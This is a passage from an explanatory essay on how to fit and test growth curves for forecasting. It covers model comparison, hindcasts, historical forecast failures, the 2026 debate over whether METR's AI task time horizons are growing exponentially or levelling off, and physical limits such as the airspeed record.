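| Typical error | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| R-squared | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Level in year 10 | 119 | 106 | 110 |
| Forecast for year 15 | 400 | 232 | 211 |
| Forecast for year 20 | 1,350 | 442 | 272 |
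| Forecast for year 30 | 15,300 | 1,220 | 298 |

In year 10 the curves are within 13% of each other. By year 20 the highest forecast is five times the lowest, and by year 30 about 50 times. The power law and the logistic are still close in year 15, so even five more years of data might not be enough to tell them apart.

R-squared is the share of the variation that a curve explains. A high R-squared is weak evidence here because the levels rise more than tenfold, and almost any smooth rising curve explains most of such a rise. A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence for the same reason. The points in this example fit a straight line on a log-log plot with an R-squared of 98.8%, but they fit one on a log plot almost as well. Both tests are even weaker for cumulative totals, because each total includes all the earlier ones and the series is bound to look smooth.

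### Information criteria

A curve with more parameters can bend to fit random errors. Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter. The two usual ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For errors that follow a bell curve, they are:

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of points, S the sum of squared errors and p the number of parameters. Lower scores are better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as too small to matter. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more points.

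| Points behind the best curve | Exponential | Power of time | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| BIC | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AIC corrected for small samples | 0.8 | 0 | 3.4 |

The models score about equally on AIC and BIC. The logistic does worse on the corrected AIC, which statisticians recommend for records this short, because it has three parameters to estimate from only eleven points. That is a reason to distrust the fitted ceiling of 300, but not to believe that growth has no ceiling. All three scores measure only how well a curve describes data like those already collected.

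### A range for the ceiling that includes "none"

A likelihood profile shows how weakly the data constrain the ceiling, which a single best estimate hides. The likelihood of a curve is the probability density it assigns to the observed data, and it falls as the squared errors grow. To make the profile, the forecaster fixes the ceiling at one value, refits the other parameters, records the likelihood, and repeats this for many ceilings. The 95% range contains every ceiling for which n ln(S/Smin) is below 3.84, where n is the number of observations, S is the sum of squared errors at that ceiling, and Smin is the smallest such sum across all ceilings.

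With the ceiling fixed at 150, S is 0.096 and the score is 4.2, which puts 150 just outside the range. A logistic with an infinitely high ceiling is an exponential, whose score is 2.6, so the range runs from about 154 to infinity. The data rule out a plateau less than about 1.4 times the latest level, but little else. Software that reports the ceiling as 300 plus or minus some amount would hide the fact that the range has no upper end.

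Another method is the bootstrap. The forecaster adds randomly chosen errors to the fitted curve to create many artificial records, refits the curve to each, and looks at the spread of the forecasts. *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (Meade and Islam, 1995) tests this and two other approaches on simulated data. If the forecaster creates the records from a logistic and refits a logistic to them, the resulting range leaves out the possibility that growth follows another curve.

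### Rolling hindcasts

A hindcast is closer to what a forecaster actually does. In the example, a forecaster in year 7 would have had eight data points. The table shows what the three curves, fitted to those points, would have predicted for the next three years.

| Curve fitted to years 0 to 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 79 | 102 | 133 | 16% |
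| Power of time | 70 | 84 | 100 | 12% |
| Logistic | 72 | 86 | 101 | 11% |
| Actual level | 67 | 101 | 107 | |

The logistic ranks first here, although it ranked last by corrected AIC. Three points with errors of 8% cannot settle the ranking. The logistic's parameters were also unstable. In year 7, its estimated ceiling was just under 200 and its estimated midpoint was year 9.8. Three years later, the estimated ceiling had risen to 300 and the midpoint had moved later, to year 11.9.

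A rolling hindcast repeats the test from every possible cut-off year and scores forecasts separately by how far ahead they look, because a curve that forecasts best at three years can do worse than others at twenty. The forecaster must choose the scale, the list of curves and the starting date using only the data available at the cut-off. Picking the power law after seeing the whole series lets later data influence the forecast.

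### Why eleven points can be worth four

The tests so far assume that the errors are independent. In real records, a recession or shortage often pushes several years in a row off the trend. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5, eleven points give an average about as precisely as four independent ones would. AIC, BIC and the likelihood profile would still treat all eleven as independent, so the profile's range would be too narrow.

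Shocks can also be permanent. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value equals last year's plus a constant trend and a random shock, so a shock in one year shifts the cost in every later year. The estimated trend is (last - first)/m, where m is the number of yearly changes, so it depends only on the first and last points. The points in between only help estimate the size of the shocks.

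Under this model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. With five yearly changes, the typical error is 1.1K at one year, 3.2K at five years and 10K at twenty. If K is 15%, the twenty-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 4.5. The uncertainty is larger still if K must be estimated from the same five changes.

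### Averaging over models

When no curve fits clearly better than the others, the forecaster can average the forecasts. For year 20 of the example, the three forecasts range from 272 to 1,350, and their geometric mean is about 545. The range matters as much as the average. The forecaster should average the levels predicted for a given year rather than the ceilings, because two of the three curves have no ceiling.

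Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed a large literature and concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple combinations often do reasonably well compared with complicated ones. Combining helps most when the models make different mistakes. Averaging the forecasts of Moore's law and Wright's law would improve accuracy little, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

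### Contests between growth curves

Nobody knows which curve produced a real series, so Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, simulated data from known processes. They collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. The data were often enough to identify a suitable class, but much less often the best model. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, they wrote that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification." They therefore combined the models, and the combined forecasts tended to outperform the individual ones.

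Young (1993), in *Technological Growth-Curves*, fitted nine growth curves to many real data series, grouped by their characteristics, and compared the forecasts. He used the results to develop a way to choose a curve from the characteristics of the data before fitting any. Choosing the curve first at least prevents a forecaster from fitting all nine and keeping the one whose forecast they prefer.

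Complicated growth curves have a poor forecasting record. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 models on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries, holding back the last 10 or 11 years of data to test the forecasts. The simple logistic, a version weighted toward recent data, and the Gompertz did better than more complex models. Meade and Islam (2001), in the review *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, concluded that no diffusion model is best for every process and that simpler ones tend to forecast better. They also found that a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is hard to improve on, and that accurate short-term forecasts are a good sign that a model suits the series.

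These results favor sigmoids, but they come from studies of diffusion, where some ceiling almost certainly exists. Results for technical performance are more mixed. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) examined 25 technologies in six markets, including batteries, printers and lighting. It proposed the Step And Wait model, in which performance improves in jumps separated by periods without progress. According to Tsai and colleagues, this model predicted the last five years of each series better than the alternatives, including the logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves and Moore's law. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its counterpart for data storage, held for all technologies even within one market.

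Several smaller studies in the review by Tsai and colleagues also found that models other than plain sigmoids and exponentials forecast best. For the height of concrete skyscrapers and the performance of passenger aircraft, the best forecasts came from equations that link a technology to its components, such as an aircraft to its engines. For patents on lasers and similar light sources, a general time-series method outperformed the Bass curve. Some of these comparisons used very little data, including one on the efficiency of white organic LEDs that fitted methods to four yearly values and predicted the next four.

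Few published forecasts undergo such tests. Of the 327 papers that Tsai and colleagues read in full, only 25 both described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against held-out data. Their search ended in 2022, and more recent tests come mainly from AI. In the 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a log-sigmoid predicted the later scores of one training run better than a straight line did, but the straight line was better for another run. A separate dispute that year concerned the time horizons of AI models.

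### Hindcasts of technology costs

The largest comparisons use cost data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It fitted each law to the years before every possible cut-off and used the fit to predict the later years. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on annual production was less accurate at short range, and a law that combined annual and cumulative production was less accurate at long range.

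The sixth law, by the economist William Nordhaus, combines Wright's and Moore's laws. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the statistical comparison.

Wright's law narrowly outperformed the other laws, but its forecasts assume that future production is known. More importantly, none of the six laws has a floor on cost. The study therefore shows that simple trends without a limit can forecast costs usefully, but it does not test whether they forecast better than a curve with a limit.

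Nagy and colleagues also measured how quickly forecasts get worse. They projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond tested their random walk model in a similar way. They estimated each trend from only five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Allowing for correlation between successive shocks accounted for the difference. Longer histories gave better forecasts in tests with up to 16 yearly changes, so older data were informative. Tests with up to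 35 changes gave similar results, although only five technologies had records that long.

Correcting for correlation can change the estimated probability of rare outcomes. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With the same trend and shocks but no correlation, their formula would give a little over 1%.

At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast. The choice of data may hide more such shortfalls. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting from the middle of a series could not have known which technologies to drop, so the remaining 53 overstate how often a falling cost keeps falling. Many of the chemical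 series also stop in the early 1970s, because they come from a book published in 1972.

### Forecasts that expected levelling too soon

Peak oil is the best-known failed forecast of this kind. Hubbert assumed a sigmoid for cumulative extraction, but Sandberg and colleagues note that not all later predictions of a peak came from direct sigmoid fits. The record is therefore better evidence against confident predictions of a peak than against the sigmoid model.

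Official solar forecasts are weaker evidence against sigmoids. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* expected yearly additions of solar power to level off or even fall, while deployment kept growing. But these outlooks are scenarios built from assumptions about policies, costs and demand, not logistic curves fitted to past installations to estimate a ceiling. The agency's forecasters placed the slowdown too close to the present, as many people who fit logistic curves also do.

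The failed COVID-19 forecasts of 2020 are more direct evidence, because the forecasters did fit sigmoids to the early rise, and the ceilings they estimated were far too low.

### Forecasts that missed a slowdown

The 1960 population formula is the clearest case of a forecast that overestimated growth, although Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola rather than an exponential. Standard models of the early AIDS epidemic in the United States implied exponential growth and failed to predict the slowdown. A sigmoid would also have been wrong, because the number of cases was not near a ceiling.

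The aircraft speed record leveled off. Astral Codex Ten describes a rise through three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, until the last reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An exponential fitted during the rise would have failed badly, but Astral Codex Ten does not cite anyone who published such a forecast.

Experts can miss a slowdown without extrapolating a curve. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. These forecasts were based on expert opinion, so they are not evidence for or against exponential fits.

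Neither list shows how often each mistake happens, because people remember and collect the striking failures. For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that is T years old has an s/(T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. The result depends on which start date the forecaster uses. In the constructed example, the chance of a break within five years is 33% counting from the first measurement, and 20% counting from the invention ten years earlier.

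## The dispute over exponential growth in AI time horizons

In 2026, a public dispute over one short data series raised many of these problems. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, had reported that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was growing exponentially. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania replied that a sigmoid fitted METR's data better and that the curve's midpoint had already passed. New AI models soon provided data for testing both curves.

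### From task results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a skilled person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. For most tasks, the team timed skilled people and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task.

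Next they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h - log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. For example, if a model has a horizon of two hours and completes 80% of 24-minute tasks, the formula gives it a 20% chance on ten-hour tasks. This logistic curve describes one model's results, so it can't be used to infer how horizons grow from one model to the next.

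The hours in a time horizon are human working time, so METR (2026) stresses that a four-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for four hours. AI models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

The figure also depends on which people and tasks METR uses. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some software issues as the software's maintainers did. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions how realistic the tasks are. Kwa and colleagues had tested this by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback. Each additional kind lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, but models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

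This suggests that the horizons may be too high even if the trend is right. For a long forecast, the trend matters more than the current level. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a 39-minute horizon that doubles every 218 days would reach a month of work in 4.8 years. This would take another 0.6 years if the true starting horizon were half as long, and another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

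### METR's exponential fit

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. If extended, the line would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. The horizon seemed to be growing faster among models released since 2024, but there were only a few of them.

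An exponential model explained at least 96% of the variation, while linear and hyperbolic models of the time horizon fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, whose doubling time keeps shortening, but thought 12 frontier models were too few to justify the extra parameters. They also rejected a logistic model because the trend showed no signs of levelling off, which made it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

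### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed METR's exponential trend. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, and its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

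Ge and colleagues say that an earlier version of METR's paper placed a sigmoid's inflection point far in the future. They wanted to show that such forecasts are fragile, but accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

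They do not state the ceiling, but it should be roughly three to four hours. A logistic's ceiling is twice its level at the midpoint, and o3, which came out seven weeks before the midpoint, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. As in many failed sigmoid forecasts, the midpoint was close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling was not far above the latest level.

Before the paper appeared, METR had already estimated a horizon above the ceiling, 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. But the 95% range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

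### Why errors of 27 and 340 are not comparable

Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the time horizon, whereas METR had fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Comparing the two curves by their errors in the horizon therefore favours the sigmoid.

When errors are measured in minutes, a curve that misses o3's 110-minute horizon by 20% adds about 32 to the mean squared error of the 15 models from that miss alone, which is more than the sigmoid's entire error. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds, ten times too long, adds less than 0.01 from that miss. The early models therefore have almost no influence on the sigmoid, although they count fully in METR's fit.

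A rough calculation shows that this sigmoid must fit those models badly. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes about six months before the fitted midpoint. A logistic curve with a ceiling of three to four hours can pass near that point only if its early doubling time is 100 days or less. Extended back to 2019, such a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thousandth of a second, while the measured value was 2 seconds. The sigmoid closely fits the models of 2024 and 2025 but not the whole series.

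The sigmoid also has three parameters, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the same data they used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair". A fairer comparison would fit both curves on the same scale and test their predictions on later AI models.

### A product of base and reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, based on the idea that two technologies drove progress in turn. One is the base model, which improved as developers used more data and larger models. The other is reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with o1-preview in September 2024. The formula is:

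horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are each logistic functions of time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The formula multiplies the two technologies because reasoning works better on a stronger base model. In the fit, base ability reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026.

The second date is much less certain than the first. Only eight of the 15 models were released in or after September 2024, and the last came out more than six months before the fitted midpoint of the reasoning curve. The upper half of that curve is therefore an extrapolation from its early rise.

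Ge and colleagues also tried this model with exponentials in place of the two logistics. The mean squared error was 204 with logistics and 2,875 with exponentials, and they took this difference as support for plateauing. But the exponential version can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if γ2 is close to zero, and that curve had an error of only 340. Ge and colleagues fitted both product models to successes and failures on individual tasks, so much of the difference may come from the method of fitting.

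They support the idea with a theorem about k logistic curves multiplied together:

f(x) = σ(x - α) × σ(x - 2α) × ... × σ(x - kα)

Here x is time and the midpoints are at least two units apart. Before the first midpoint, every factor grows almost exponentially at a relative rate of 1, so the product grows at a relative rate of about k. Each factor stops contributing to this growth soon after its midpoint. After the last midpoint, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling.

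With three factors whose midpoints are four units apart, the relative growth rate falls from about 3 at the start to about 2 halfway between the first two midpoints, 1 halfway between the last two, and 0.1 two units after the last midpoint. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential growth with a declining base. A series of breakthroughs can therefore keep growth going for a long time, although the gains from each one level off.

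The theorem assumes a fixed number of breakthroughs, so it does not show that AI has reached the last one. It also assumes that all the factors grow from the start at the same initial rate, so the product's percentage growth can only slow down. METR's horizons, however, had been growing faster since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that speedup because it adds reasoning partway through, but the theorem does not cover factors that are added later.

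### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, around the time Ge and colleagues posted their paper. METR estimates the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The table compares this estimate with approximate values from the competing curves for the same month.

| Curve | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid | under 3 to 4 hours |
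| Ge and colleagues' product model | close to METR's long-run line |
| METR's long-run line, doubling every 207 days | about 2.6 hours |
| METR's trend for 2024 models, doubling every 143 days, extended from o3 | about 7.7 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The single sigmoid failed, because even half of the measured horizon is well above its ceiling. Astral Codex Ten ranked it first in a list of forecasts that expected a slowdown too soon. METR's move to a larger set of tasks in the meantime does not explain the gap, because Opus 4.5's horizon barely changed, from 289 minutes on the old set to 293 in METR's later figures.

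METR's long-run exponential trend, with a doubling time of seven months, also predicted far too low a time horizon for Opus 4.6, so the result does not support that trend. The result fits better with the faster growth since 2024, which Kwa and colleagues had noticed but considered uncertain.

The product model is harder to judge because its forecast, according to Ge and colleagues, stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Measurements from early 2026 therefore count against both forecasts about equally and cannot show which is right about the following years.

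The new data do cast doubt on the height of the product model's plateau. Once reasoning reaches the midpoint of its curve, the rest of the curve can at most double the horizon, and base ability was by then 18 months past its own midpoint. METR's line gives about four hours for June 2026, so the model's ceiling is probably not much above eight hours, which Opus 4.6 had already exceeded. Refitting the model to the new data would raise the ceiling but produce a different forecast.

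In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks do not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the model's exact horizon is uncertain, but the result is further evidence against a ceiling of three to four hours.

### Epoch AI's comparison on later data

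Epoch AI compared growth curves using rolling hindcasts, a method Ge and colleagues had not used. It covered four measures of AI ability: the logarithm of METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it tested eight curves, judging them mainly by their error in predicting the next six months.

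On the first three measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher, and their trend was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

This supports part of Ge and colleagues' explanation. The trend did change when reasoning models arrived, although Epoch AI notes that developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computing power models use to answer. But by April 2026 the new trend showed no sign of the slowdown that the single sigmoid implied.

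A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

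None of the eight curves Epoch AI fitted has a ceiling. A fit made of two straight lines could have shown a slowdown, but the five curved fits could only bend upwards. The comparison is therefore good evidence that growth had accelerated, but it did not test whether an S-curve with a distant ceiling would predict equally well.

### Equally good fits, very different forecasts

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did include a ceiling. He used the same statistical model to fit four trends in AI ability to METR's task results. In this model, the average difficulty of a task rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Steady growth in ability therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon.

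The four trends fitted the data about equally well, but the table shows how much their average forecasts differ. A power law in ability can curve upwards or downwards, and the one fitted here curved upwards.

| Trend in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
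| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Moss links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures group's forecasts of automated programming. With the straight line, his 95% range for reaching that threshold is June 2031 to October 2033. He warns that such ranges are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

A METR researcher replied that the full series since 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law. Moss then added the older models, and the four trends still fitted about equally well. His data did not include Opus 4.6, so they do not show whether the S-curve would fit as well with that model included. But because Moss's S-curve describes ability, it does not cap the horizon near three or four hours, so the failure of Ge and colleagues' sigmoid does not rule it out.

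### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shortening. One argument for it rests on a point made by Kwa and colleagues, that an AI's 50% horizon would be infinite if it could complete every task that human experts can, however long, at least half the time. An exponential stays finite at every date, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI arrived. The argument does not show whether or when anyone will build such an AI.

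Another argument comes from work by Sinha and colleagues, cited by Ge and colleagues, which shows that small gains in the accuracy of each step can add up to exponential growth in task length. Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and each step fails independently with probability e. When e is small, the AI can complete tasks of about 0.693/e steps half the time. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%.

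If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the number of steps grows exponentially. If the error rate falls linearly to zero, the number of steps grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite when the error rate reaches zero. But if the error rate never falls below 0.1%, the number of steps never exceeds about 693.

A mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, because an AI can notice it and try something else. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of the 31 failures they examined for a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 for o1. Better recovery lengthens the time horizon even if the AI makes mistakes on individual steps as often as before.

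Kwa and colleagues think AI will likely automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time to a one-month horizon. But they expect limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat. They also note that the recent acceleration may have been a one-time gain from the easiest improvements in training models to carry out long series of actions. In that case, growth would slow again once those improvements ran out.

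The data give little guidance on an infinite horizon. Moss also fitted a model in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimated date was practically the same as his starting assumption. Anyone who expects such a date, or a ceiling, needs reasons from outside METR's series.

The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that longer horizons may mainly reflect longer and more expensive runs. This could be part of the explanation, but most models in METR's 2025 study stopped improving well before they used up their token allowance. More than 80% of successful runs also cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay for the same task. Longer runs alone would not have produced the trend for those models, but newer models may use much more computing power.

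### When the tasks run out

Testing the product model's plateau would require reliable measurements from after July 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, and that the method seems difficult to extend beyond tasks of about 30 hours.

To keep up with improving models, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the range for Opus 4.5's time horizon, but the upper end was still 2.3 times the estimate. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated".

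Long tasks are also hard to time. In a reply to Moss, a statistician who works with METR said that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. The lengths of the others were estimates. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

Short-term changes in the trend are hard to see because there are so few tasks at each length. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the plot shows a trend over several years but argues that it is too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Such data are far too imprecise to date a midpoint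 to a particular day in June 2025.

Task length may also become a worse guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

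This did not remove the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that among longer tasks, difficulty might level off again or rise unusually steeply. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours turned out to be almost equally hard, a small gain in ability could more than triple the horizon. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the horizon could stall while models kept improving.

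Researchers who refit the trend also have to decide how to treat the highest estimates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents and the software business, follows METR's rule and leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable measurements but removes the results that would best show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

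## Estimating limits from physics, inputs and successor technologies

Forecasters can rarely tell from past data alone where growth will end, so they also have to look at what the growth depends on. A law of physics, the size of a market or the supply of an input can each set an upper limit.

An upper bound on a quantity limits how long it can grow exponentially. If the quantity is now y and grows at a constant relative rate k, it reaches the bound L after a time ln(L/y)/k. For example, a quantity that doubles every year and is at a thousandth of its physical limit can keep doubling for about ten years at most. Growth may slow much sooner for other reasons, so the bound gives only the latest time at which exponential growth could end.

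### The airspeed record

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks people could have used engineering and economics to predict the plateau in the airspeed record. An engineer could have worked out the engines' top speed, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next kind of engine. He offers this only as his understanding of the history, but the record broadly supports him.

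| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine with propeller | 755 km/h |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 km/h |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 km/h |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with bypass | 3,332 km/h |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with bypass | 3,530 km/h |

Propellers waste much of the engine's power in shock waves once their blade tips reach the speed of sound. The tips move faster than the aircraft because they spin as well as travel forward. At 755 km/h (210 metres a second), the top speed in 1939, the tips reach the speed of sound near the ground when they spin at about 267 metres a second. The fastest piston aircraft have since reached only about 850 km/h, 13% more.

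Heat limits how fast turbojets can fly. Air that slows in the engine's intake warms to T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the outside temperature in kelvin and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere T is about 220, so the air reaches roughly 120 °C at Mach 2, 425 °C at Mach 3.3 and 1,050 °C at Mach 5. The SR-71's engines tolerated about 427 °C at the front of the compressor, which corresponds to about 3,500 km/h.

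Alexander attributes this limit to ramjets, which have no compressor. The SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. A pure ramjet can fly faster, so the limit applied to only one design. The rocket-powered X-15 had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it does not count towards this record because a bomber carried it into the air. In 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A flew at nearly Mach 10 with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic.

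Faster flight was possible, but few customers wanted to pay for it. Satellites could photograph territory without risking a crew. Airlines found even Mach 2 too expensive, and Concorde left service in 2003. An engineer in 1965 could have estimated the turbojet's limit accurately, but whether the speed record would stop there depended on demand for a successor.

Extrapolation would have been far less accurate. An exponential curve through the speed records of 1945 and 1965 predicts about 140,000 km/h for 2026, roughly 3.5 times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

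### How successive S-curves add up

If successors keep arriving, a series of S-curves can produce steady growth. Suppose each generation of a technology adds a logistic rise ten times as large as the one before. The midpoints are ten years apart, and each rise takes six years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In an endless series, the total grows exactly tenfold every ten years. The average relative growth rate is ln(10)/10, or 23% a year, even though every generation levels off.

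If a new generation arrives every D years and each is r times as large as the last, the total grows at an average rate of ln(r)/D per year. The speed of each generation's rise affects only how bumpy the total looks. The product of sigmoids that Ge and colleagues proposed for AI relies on a similar succession, but with a fixed number of steps.

The table compares this series with two others. In one, the generation due in year 20 arrives ten years late and delays all later ones by ten years, and in the other it never arrives.

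| Year | All on time | Ten years late | No successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| 15 | 134 | 109 | 109 |
| 20 | 618 | 112 | 111 |
| 25 | 1,340 | 136 | 111 |
| 30 | 6,180 | 618 | 111 |
| 40 | 61,800 | 6,180 | 111 |

In year 20, the totals in the last two columns differ by less than 1%, so a forecaster could not tell from performance data whether the successor was late or missing, though evidence about designs in the laboratory might help. Once the late successor takes off, growth returns to its old percentage rate but stays ten years behind the original trend, at a tenth of the level. If only one generation is late and the next keeps its original date, the total is within about 8% of the original trend by year 30.

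If each interval between generations is twice as long as the last and each generation still brings a tenfold rise, the total grows over the long run as a power of time, with an exponent of ln(10)/ln(2), or about 3.3. If each interval is half as long as the last, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A succession of S-curves can therefore produce exponential, power-law or hyperbolic growth.

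### Steps and pauses in real technologies

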